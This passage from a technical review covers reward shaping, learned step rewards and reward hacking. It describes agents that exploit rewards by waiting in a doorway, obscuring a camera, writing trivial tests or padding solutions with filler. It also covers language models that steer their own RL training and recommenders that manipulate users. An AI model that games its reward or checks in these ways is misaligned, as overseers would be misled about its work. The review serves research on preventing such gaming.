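### Potentials that change during learning

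A potential learned from episode returns changes as more episodes come in. Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to this case in 2012. As Bahrpeyma states their theorem, the bonus for a move at time k must be

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s),

where the subscript marks the version of the potential. The agent receives the version that is current when it arrives in a state and must give back the same version when it leaves. Suppose a state's potential is 0.3 when the agent arrives, and an update then lowers it to 0.1. If the system deducts only 0.1 on departure, the agent has gained 0.2 for nothing. The theorem also requires that the environment and the task reward stay the same, that the potentials are bounded in a continuing task, and that the agent's actions cannot affect the potential at the end of an episode.

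Keeping the versions of the potential paired is hard because many algorithms store old steps and train on them repeatedly. If the system combines the old potential for the departure with a newer one for the arrival, the bonus terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both from the current potential restores the ordinary form of the bonus. But the next update changes the reward again, so the agent is solving a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well it will learn them.

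It is less clear how far the guarantee covers a potential fitted to the agent's own behaviour. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses the theorem to justify improving a learned potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma, however, says that if the potential depends on the current policy or the stored data, the theorem applies only to a larger problem whose states include them.

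The arithmetic supports the more permissive reading only within one episode, where the intermediate potentials cancel regardless of what caused the updates. If the potential is zero at the end, each episode's bonuses add up to minus the starting state's potential at the beginning of the episode. An agent that planned over many episodes could therefore gain by failing on purpose, because failures would lower the starting state's potential and so reduce the deduction in the next episode. Standard training does not encourage this because it gives the agent no credit for rewards in later episodes.

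### Waiting in a doorway

This example simplifies success-rate shaping and uses invented numbers. A doorway lies one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1. Eight of the ten past episodes that passed through the doorway reached the goal, so the doorway's success rate is 0.8. The agent receives a reward of half the success rate, or 0.4, for every step it spends in the doorway. The discount factor is 0.99, episodes last at most 100 steps, and the agent enters the doorway on the first step.

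An agent that leaves at once earns 0.4 + 0.99, or 1.39. One that stays until time runs out earns 25.4, and one that stays but enters the goal on the very last step earns 25.6. Waiting earns more because each extra step in the doorway adds 0.4, while delaying the goal by a step loses at most 0.01.

The system could instead use the same 0.4 as a potential, with zero potential before the doorway and at the end of the episode. Each step of waiting then earns 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.4, a loss of 0.004, and the three strategies return to their original order:

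| Strategy | 0.4 as a bonus per step | 0.4 as a potential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave at once | 1.39 | 0.99 |
| Stay, then finish on the last step | 25.6 | 0.37 |
| Stay until time runs out | 25.4 | 0 |

Refitting the success rate corrects the bonus only slowly. If agents stay in the doorway and never finish, each episode counts as a failure and lowers the rate. But leaving at once does not beat staying until the rate falls below about 0.032, and starting from eight successes in ten, that takes 243 failures. (The calculation counts each episode once. If the system counted every visit, three wasted episodes would be enough.)

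If agents finish on the last step, no correction comes. The system records each such episode as a success, so the success rate rises and waiting earns more reward. After 90 such episodes, the rate is 0.98 and the strategy earns 31.3. As in the corridor, the agent has influenced what is rewarded. With a potential-based reward, late finishes would raise the success rate just as much, but the agent would gain nothing from waiting.

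### A failed attempt to make any reward safe

Advice often takes the form of a reward for actions, such as a bonus for moving right or down, and can be hard to express as a score for states. In 2015 Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any such reward into a potential. If A(s, a) is the advised reward for action a in state s, their system learns a potential for each pair of state and action by treating −A as a reward and estimating its long-run value. When this estimate settles, it satisfies on average

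Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′),

which rearranges to

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a).

The bonus is thus a difference of potentials, and on average it equals the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated that it would shift action values only by the initial potential, so that starting every potential at zero would leave the best policy unchanged.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus for moving right or down. When the agent received this bonus directly, it found a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus, as in the bicycle example, and got worse over the 100 episodes. With the converted bonus, it learned faster than an agent given no bonus.

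The two claimed properties conflict, however. If the bonus equals the advice on average at every step, it also equals the advice in total, so the agent is again maximising the task reward plus the advice. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. The proof added up the bonuses from the first step of learning, when the potential was still zero. For an action chosen later, the remaining bonuses add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the current potential. This total differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best.

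Behboudian and colleagues demonstrated the failure on a four-cell grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that favoured moving away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent did not converge on the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, so they could not reveal the failure.

Adding the current potential back whenever the agent compares actions easily corrects the error. The corrected agent found the best route despite the bad advice, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes the learned potentials more and more negative, so the latest correction subtracts more than the earlier bonuses added. Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping), which leaves the reward unchanged. It learns the value of the advice separately and uses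 that value to influence the choice of actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. In their small tasks, PIES learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice.

Later methods allow other bonuses to preserve the best policy, each under its own conditions. Bahrpeyma describes generalized reward matching, which subtracts every bonus again before the episode ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that an action that is worse for the task does not have a higher total value than a better one. According to Bahrpeyma, this method kept the benefit of an exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did not. Its guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy.

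### Step rewards with the right total

Return redistribution replaces the original reward, so it needs a different argument. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two reward schemes strictly return-equivalent if they give the same expected total for every episode, and they prove that such schemes have the same best policies. In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. A policy and its environment together determine how likely each possible episode is. The reward scheme plays no part in this.
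2. The policy's expected return is the total reward of each episode, weighted by the episode's probability.
3. If both schemes give every episode the same total, every policy has the same expected return under both, so the same policies come out best.

The argument holds however the total is split. The two steps of a successful episode could earn 50 and −49 or 0.5 and 0.5, and the best policy would be the same. A poor split affects only how quickly the agent learns. The argument also holds when the environment is random, because both schemes weight the episodes by the same probabilities.

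Without discounting, RUDDER's step rewards also fit the formula for potential-based shaping. The potential is the predicted return, which depends on the whole episode so far. The final correction adds the original return and subtracts the last prediction, which is the same as setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

The theorem assumes that the step rewards sum exactly to the return for every episode the agent could produce, including episodes it has never tried. A weaker version holds if the sum is always within ε of the true return. The policy that is best under the step rewards may then look up to ε better than it is, and the truly best policy may look up to ε worse, so choosing between them by the step rewards lowers expected return by at most 2ε.

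Methods that minimise the average error over recorded episodes do not provide such a bound. A network with an average error of 0.01 on those episodes may still assign an unfamiliar kind of episode a total reward that is 10 too high, which gives the agent a reason to seek it out. RUDDER's final correction avoids this by making the total reward equal the episode's return, however poor the predictions are.

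### Step rewards with the right ranking

SORS requires only that better episodes get higher scores. Memarian and colleagues prove that two rewards that rank all possible episodes in the same order have the same best policies, provided that the environment is deterministic, meaning that an action in a given state always leads to the same next state. In such an environment, an agent can choose any of the possible continuations after an action, so the action's value is the return of the best episode that can follow it. That episode is the same under any two rewards that give the same ranking, so both rewards favour the same actions.

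When outcomes depend on chance, the agent has to compare average returns, and a ranking of episodes does not give the sizes needed to calculate them. Suppose one action always leads to a return of 0.5, while another gives a 40% chance of 1 and otherwise 0. The certain return is better, because the gamble averages only 0.4. Now suppose the learned reward scores episodes with returns of 0, 0.5 and 1 as 0, 0.1 and 1. The order is the same, but the certain option is now worth only 0.1 and the gamble is still worth 0.4, so an agent trained on the learned reward will gamble. Neither more training nor a better fit to the ranking will help, because the learned reward already ranks every episode correctly.

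If the system records only success or failure, all successful episodes tie and so do all failures, which leaves much of the ranking undetermined. With ten successes among 100 episodes, only 900 of the 4,950 possible pairs contain a success and a failure. The other 82% are ties. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study such gaps for several kinds of data, including comparisons between episodes. They find that many rewards often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

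The theorem requires episodes with equal returns to have equal learned scores, but a network trained only to score successes above failures may score some successes far above others. In a deterministic environment, the best policy under that network would still succeed, though perhaps by a needlessly long route. When outcomes depend on chance, the best policy under that network may succeed less often than another policy would. Suppose that failures score 0, that one method always succeeds with a score of 2, and that another succeeds half of the time with a score of 10. The unreliable method has the higher expected score, 5 against 2, even though every success scores above every failure.

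Ranking by discounted returns would break some of the ties, because earlier successes would have higher returns. But the network would not learn from the ranking how large the differences should be. Memarian and colleagues say it is unreasonable to assume that anyone has a complete ranking of all possible episodes.

### Rewards that never disagree

A step reward that preserves the best policy can still make an agent worse during training, when the agent mostly follows policies that are far from the best. Skalse, Howe and colleagues formally define this problem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies where one has the higher expected proxy return and the other has the higher expected true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the expected proxy return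 never lowers the expected true return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

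This changes once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. The owner gets 2 from the first robot and an average of 1.5 from the second, but the proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second an average of 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only in two trivial cases. Either one of them gives every policy the same expected return, or both rank all policies identically. A numerical example shows part of the proof. Suppose the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, so that they have the same best and worst policies. Take some other policy whose true return lies 60% of the way from worst to best, while its proxy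 return lies 80% of the way. An agent that chooses at the start to follow the best policy with probability 70% and the worst otherwise has an expected return 70% of the way up on both scales. This mixture has a higher true return than the other policy but a lower proxy return, which contradicts the assumption. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

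The result still holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to policies that are only slightly random. But if the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there are unhackable pairs of rewards in which neither reward is constant and the two rank the policies differently.

Potential-based shaping and exact redistribution satisfy the strict condition because they preserve the ranking of all policies. A reward that only ranks episodes correctly generally does not, even in a deterministic environment, because the agent's policy can be random. Suppose again that the episodes have true returns of 0, 0.5 and 1, and that the agent can choose among them. Always choosing 1 is the best policy under both rewards. But under the learned reward, a policy that chooses 1 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise scores higher than one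 that always chooses 0.5, although its true expected return is lower (0.4 rather than 0.5). Agents explore partly at random, so they can follow such policies during training.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts every disagreement, however small, even about policies that training is very unlikely to find. A hackable reward also need not lead to hacking. They cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimising hand-built proxy rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine cases. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts. Under this definition, a proxy that is correlated with the true reward on a reference policy is hackable only if the policy that is best under the proxy has a lower true return than the reference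 policy. A small disagreement about which of two poor policies is better would not make a proxy hackable.

### Imperfect training

Theorems about the best policy assume that training finds it. Deep reinforcement learning often settles on a worse policy, so even a reward that meets every condition does not guarantee a good result. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that proving RUDDER converges to the best policy is difficult because learning can get stuck at suboptimal points. Adding the same constant to every potential makes no difference in theory, but Bahrpeyma cites experiments with neural networks in which it made shaping measurably more effective.

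Weak optimisation can also hide a flaw in the reward. In the doorway example, an agent that has never tried waiting will leave at once, and its learning curve will look normal. If it later discovers the higher-reward strategy, its behaviour may change abruptly. Skalse and colleagues cite such a jump on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, where an improved algorithm found a way of cartwheeling that scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. Their definition therefore makes no assumption about how close training comes to the optimum, and depends on whether any improvement in the proxy could make the true return worse.

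## Formal models and small simulations of agents that steer their own reward

Most of the theorems so far are about which policy is best under a given step reward. They leave open whether training ever encourages an agent to act in order to influence its future reward, when the system fits that reward to the agent's own episodes. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), which studies agents that learn a reward and maximise it at the same time.

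### Which parent to ask

The main example is a child hesitating between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to value and adopts the answer. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who adopts the banker reward gets 10, while one who adopts the doctor reward gets 1.

In the formal model, a history *h* is the complete record of the agent's actions and observations, and a reward *R* assigns one number to each history. A reward-learning process assigns each candidate reward a probability P(R | h) of being the right one after history *h*. For the child, the history is one question and one answer, and the answer "banker" gives the banker reward a probability of 1.

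Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say. Suppose that they agree with each other, but the child doesn't know on which career. The child can then only discover the answer. Write μ for an environment, which here means the pair of answers that the parents would give. A process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) ties the reward to the environment, so that

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

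The history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Now suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father is certain to say "doctor". The child chooses a reward by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. Armstrong and colleagues define riggability using the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if the expected average is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point onwards, and riggable otherwise.

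Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether each parent would answer "banker" or "doctor". The chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the reward depends on whom the child asks and not on the environment alone, so the child can still influence it.

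### A chess player that prefers to lose

An agent can exploit an unriggable process too. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent should still swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

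Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. If the model includes enough possible environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected rewards and the same best behaviour. For the parents who toss coins, the counterpart uses odd mixtures of the two rewards. If both parents would say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. If they would disagree, it is half of each. These two cases are equally likely when the child asks the mother and hears "banker", so the mixtures average out to the plain banker reward. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that an unriggable process learns anything sensible.

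### Paying to steer

With a riggable process, an agent may even choose an action that is worse under every possible reward. In the example where the parents are certain to disagree, suppose that asking the mother lowers the return by 1 under either reward. Asking her gives 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father gives 1, so the child asks the mother. But asking the father would have been better by 1 under both the banker reward and the doctor reward. The child accepts this certain loss to end up with the more generous reward.

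The best policy under an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss. Under a riggable process it may or may not, but Armstrong and colleagues prove that one can always relabel the candidate rewards, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the best policy does. A particular riggable process may therefore be harmless as it stands, but its structure does not rule out such a loss.

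They also trained agents on a small grid with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action. Money is one step north of the starting square, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west, and the mother is two steps east. Every move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the agent has asked a parent, it gives each career reward half weight. The mother's answer counts as correct.

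| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own reward | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a coin toss | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the agent has trained enough to know what the mother will say, but the banker reward gets full weight only after she has said it. The agent walks over to ask her and then back to the money, which wastes four moves. In the second row, it avoids both parents because either answer would leave it with the doctor reward. It goes straight for the money and counts half of the 10. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer, and half of the time he contradicts the mother.

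### What the reward would have been

The counterfactual agent in the last column pursues the reward that a fixed policy would have led to, here the policy of walking straight to the mother. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that must maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour. This agent can write the message itself, but forging it achieves nothing if the agent must instead maximise what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on.

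Write π₀ for the fixed policy. The construction turns any learning process into an uninfluenceable one by setting

P(R | μ) = sum over all h of P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h).

The agent's own policy does not appear on the right-hand side, so its actions can only provide information about μ.

One drawback of this remedy is that the agent has to work out what would have happened under a policy it isn't following, which Everitt and colleagues note can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction from its designers if they would not have made it under the fixed policy. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to decide a great deal in advance.

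### Applying the definitions to episode returns

A learned step reward depends on many episodes, so the history has to cover the whole training run. The environment fixes the rule that entering the bottom cell of the corridor gives a reward of 1, so the agent can learn this rule but cannot change it. A system that used returns only as evidence about the rule would be uninfluenceable. Suppose the system starts out thinking the top and bottom cells are equally likely to be the rewarded one. The agent can find out which it is by going to either end, but before it sets off, the belief the system can be expected to hold afterwards is 50% for each cell, whichever way the agent plans to go.

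When step rewards are learned by averaging returns, a move's reward depends on the policy's later habits as well as on the move itself, so the process is riggable. Suppose the policy always follows a move up from the middle cell with three moves down. Every episode containing that move then succeeds, and the move's average return is 1. If the policy always continues to the top instead, the average is 0 in the same corridor. The seven successful detours in the earlier example raised the step reward for going up, but seven that ran out of time would have lowered it from 1/3 to 0.1.

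Other methods give agents less opportunity to steer their own reward. The rewards in the formal model are totals for complete histories. With RUDDER's final correction, the agent's behaviour can change how the method splits an episode's return among the steps, but not the undiscounted total. SORS doesn't guarantee that the total stays fixed, because its loss depends only on the order within pairs of recorded episodes, and the policy influences which pairs are available. Retraining the reward on fresh data can correct a distortion, but only if the new episodes contain evidence against it.

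The counterfactual remedy would fit the step reward to the episodes that some fixed policy would have produced. In tasks with sparse rewards, that policy may never succeed, leaving the learner nothing to fit. A better fixed policy would help, but the designer may not have one. An uninfluenceable process also would not correct a bad outcome measure, such as the CoastRunners score.

### A feedback loop is not yet an incentive

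Riggability means that a policy can change the learned reward. It does not mean that training will favour policies because they do so. Let θ be the parameters of the policy, φ the parameters of the step reward, and J(θ, φ) the total step reward that the policy can expect per episode. An ordinary policy update moves θ in the direction of

∂J(θ, φ)/∂θ

while holding φ fixed. The policy's new episodes then go to the reward learner, which produces new parameters φ′. To credit the policy for this change, the update would need a second term, the effect of the new reward on the later policy's expected total multiplied by the current policy's effect on the new reward:

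∂J(θ′, φ′)/∂φ′ × dφ′/dθ.

Standard training leaves this term out. (LIRPG and BARFI calculate the opposite effect, that of the reward on the policy.)

The two cases should lead to different behaviour. In a feedback loop without an incentive to steer, as with the corridor detour, the agent only takes actions that already earn reward. An agent with an incentive to steer would also accept less reward now to make the reward function give higher rewards later. Ordinary updates make that sacrifice rarer because it is a worse action under the current reward function.

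Everitt and colleagues analyse the same distinction in a small grid with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward mistakenly pays for rocks. If the agent passes a square that represents the user, the user corrects the reward. Two other squares let the agent switch the payment for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. The best behaviour depends on how the agent evaluates the future:

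- An agent that maximises whatever reward will be in force at each future step sets both payments to +1 and collects everything.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward, but foresees that a changed reward would change its later actions, avoids the user and the switches and keeps collecting rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its current reward and ignores the possibility of change has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the switches. It receives the correction and collects diamonds.

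Everitt and colleagues call the principle behind the last two designs current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Schmidhuber's 2007 work. Ordinary policy training between refits resembles the last design because it treats the current step reward as if it would not change.

The agent lacks an incentive to change its reward function only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect it, an agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another is that the reward for a state doesn't depend on what the reward function has become by the time the agent reaches that state. The result also covers only changes to the reward function. An agent may still have reason to falsify the sensor data that the reward function receives, as in Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical self-driving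 car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

The choice of algorithm also matters. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies agents whose actions a supervisor sometimes overrides. Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if nobody intervened, even when that policy earns less reward. Methods that compare whole policies by the reward each one actually collected learn to work around the supervisor. The supervisor changes actions, not rewards, so the result applies to learned rewards only by analogy, but it suggests that changing the training algorithm can create a new incentive.

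### When steering earns credit

If the reward changes during an episode, ordinary return maximisation is enough to create an incentive to steer it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this for people whose preferences shift as they use an AI system. In one example, a recommender can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist by recommending conspiracy content. The first such recommendation has a reward of −100, because the user dislikes it, and each later one has a reward of +100, because the user's tastes have changed. Steering the user is therefore the best policy over more than two steps.

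Carroll and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to influence the reward if every optimal policy makes the reward change differently from how it would if the agent did nothing. They prove that in deterministic problems with two possible rewards and a one-way switch between them, if the average reward the agent can earn after the switch is higher than the best it can earn without switching, then every optimal policy switches when the horizon is long enough.

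The same reasoning applies to a step reward that the system refits halfway through a long episode. Suppose an action in the first half reduces the agent's reward by 1 but raises the reward for each of the 50 steps after the refit by 0.1. The agent loses 1 and gains 5, and both amounts count toward the return it is trained to maximise. If the system refits only between episodes, the gain falls outside that return. But shortening the horizon does not remove every incentive to influence the reward. Carroll and colleagues also describe a recommender that chooses clickbait because it looks only one step ahead and so misses the later loss of trust.

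Credit can also arise when training selects among learners over several updates. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training. In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's present reward by 0.5 but raises its next reward by 1. The learning algorithm counts only the present reward, so the agent should always defect.

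Simple learners almost always did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. It periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth and randomly varies their settings. Each learner still updated itself on present reward alone, but with large populations the agents often cooperated. Learners that had given up some reward earlier to get more later scored better by the time of the comparison, so selection favoured them. In a second test, a learner had to predict two random numbers. A deliberately bad guess about one made the other easier to predict at the next step, and population-based training again produced learners that did this.

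Q-learning with no population and no weight on the future also failed the dilemma test in three of five runs, cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. This complicates the distinction between a loop and an incentive. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so it usually cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although defecting earns more after either previous move. The corridor's averaging rule makes a similar mistake when it credits a move with the consequences of the policy's habits. A biased estimate can thus produce behaviour that looks like an investment in future reward, even when the agent gives future reward no weight.

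Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that when one learner sacrificed reward, the next one benefited. In both tests, this brought behaviour close to the original, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The rotation did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users more.

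If developers keep the training runs with the highest learned step reward after several refits, they may select policies that have inflated the reward. Choosing runs by measured outcome removes the advantage of inflating the reward, but it still favours any policy that exploits a fault in the measure.

A model that understands its training could also steer it without any such credit. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models can influence the result of reinforcement learning through what they explore, and that current models sometimes reason explicitly about doing so when they have enough information about their training. The motive would come from goals the model already has, so analyzing the training objective alone would miss it.

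The small simulations are good evidence that agents can steer their own reward, and they show how. Krueger and colleagues deliberately made their tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed, so we can't infer from a cooperation rate of 80% in such a test how often large systems steer their rewards. The designers of a toy problem decide how much the agent loses and gains by steering, and they give it few alternatives. In a large system, steering might be much harder to discover than an ordinary improvement at the task.

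Experiments with language models in similar toy worlds narrow this gap only slightly. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt a well-known set of safety gridworlds as text. When they trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward, the difference between that reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour grew. The visible reward was fixed, so this is evidence about faulty measures, not about agents steering their reward. Toy scores can also easily mislead. One model did very well on a test of whether agents accept interruption, but only because it mistook the interruption square for an object to collect.

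### Judging steps without their outcomes

If credit for later rewards creates the incentive, a designer can withhold that credit. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train each step only on its immediate reward. This alone would make the agent short-sighted, so an overseer adds a reward for how useful the step seems likely to be later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way may have an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

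The MONA paper tests its method on a task in which a language model's first step helps determine the reward for its second. The model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to solve it. The first reward depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the problem well. The second depends on how many of the tests the code passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the full problem. Its reward was high, but it did badly on separate, better tests. MONA used the same rewards but gave the test-writing step no credit for the later code. The model then earned less reward but wrote better code, and this held over ten runs of each method.

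The base model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this artificial instruction probably affected what the model explored.

In a second environment, an agent on a grid must push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. Each block earns 1, so an agent that first uses a block to obscure the camera's view can push in both and earn 2. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. The MONA agent did not, because its training did not credit the earlier step with the reward for the second block. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's judgements, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, there was a planning horizon at which the agent performed well without obscuring the camera's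 view.

MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also sacrifices some performance, because the agent won't learn a good long-term strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a move that expert players at first took for a mistake. They do not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, when they judged the risks still limited.

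When step rewards are learned from returns, the most important condition is that the overseer's approval of a step must not depend on what actually happened afterward. Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a separate, frozen policy finish the episode and using its return. Multi-step exploits reappeared, even though the agent was still trained only on immediate reward, because it had learned to take first steps that helped the frozen policy score well.

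Return redistribution violates this condition by design, since a method such as RUDDER rewards each step with the change in predicted return. Suppose a network has been trained on enough episodes of the camera task to predict a return of 1 while the camera has a clear view and 2 once a block obscures it. Ignoring the small penalty for each move, the step that blocks the camera then immediately receives a reward of 1. A completely short-sighted agent would learn to take that step, because the step reward already includes the credit that MONA was meant to withhold.

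## Experiments that train language models on learned step rewards

Mathematics problems are convenient for testing for gaming because a program can check the final answer against the known one while a second model scores the steps. Researchers can then see whether step scores and correct answers rise together. Several groups have trained language models on such scores since 2023. Their models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

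### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model learns from solutions with individually labeled steps. The labels usually come from people or from outcomes, and the system learns its step reward from episode returns only when the labels come from outcomes.

PRM800K is the best-known set of human step labels, in which people marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers first had to agree with reference labels at least 75% of the time. Most of the solutions were wrong overall, but many of the steps were correct. A model trained on these labels predicts whether a step is correct.

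Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with outcomes. To label a step, their system gives the solution up to that point to another language model, the completer, which finishes it N times. The system then checks the final answers:

soft label = share of the N continuations that reach the correct answer

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches it, otherwise 0.

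If two of eight continuations are correct, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels from eight continuations. Hard labels can overrate weak steps, since a step that leaves the completer with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt still gets a label of 1 more than half the time.

The soft label is close to the corridor's averaging rule, because it is the average return of episodes that continue from the step. But a fixed completer produces those episodes, so the label depends on the completer's ability and not on the policy's later behavior. A capable completer may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a correct step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found such labels are often worse than human ones. Outcome labels also do not discourage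 filler. A step that contributes nothing usually keeps the previous step's label, because the completer can finish the solution just as well as before.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two kinds of target correctness and value. A correctness label records whether the step itself is right, while a value label records the chance that the solution will succeed.

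Training on Math-Shepherd's step rewards improved Mistral-7B, an open model that Wang, Li and colleagues had already tuned on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Training on rewards from a learned outcome model raised accuracy to only 81.8% and 31.3%. A second model, LLaMA2-7B, also improved more with step rewards than with outcome-model rewards. The comparison omits an obvious baseline, which is rewarding the model directly for a correct final answer.

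### Scores that add up

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They labelled steps from outcomes, using eight continuations and the hard rule. Their policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Qwen2, Alibaba's family of open models. It received a reward of 5 for a correct answer, plus the score of every step.

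The outcome reward alone raised accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the training data, and later passes lowered it further. The policy had learned to write many short steps. In one example, it wrote five sensible steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then kept adding steps of a single word or emoji. The filler steps shown scored 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total came to 146. At 0.13 per step, 39 filler steps earn more reward than a correct answer.

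In this example, the reward model had given the filler low scores. The filler still raised the policy's total reward because the scores were never negative and the training algorithm added them up. Poor detection was also part of the problem, since Gao and colleagues found that unnecessary steps could score highly. When they inserted nonsense steps or copies of a middle step into a correct solution, the total rose. Even with common remedies such as a fixed penalty per step, a padded solution could still have a higher total than the original.

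They proposed two changes to the step reward. The first, called Clip, subtracts a threshold η and removes anything positive:

reward for step k = min(score(k) − η, 0).

Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones cost something, so padding cannot raise the total. The second, called Delta, pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

reward for step k = score(k) − score(k + 1).

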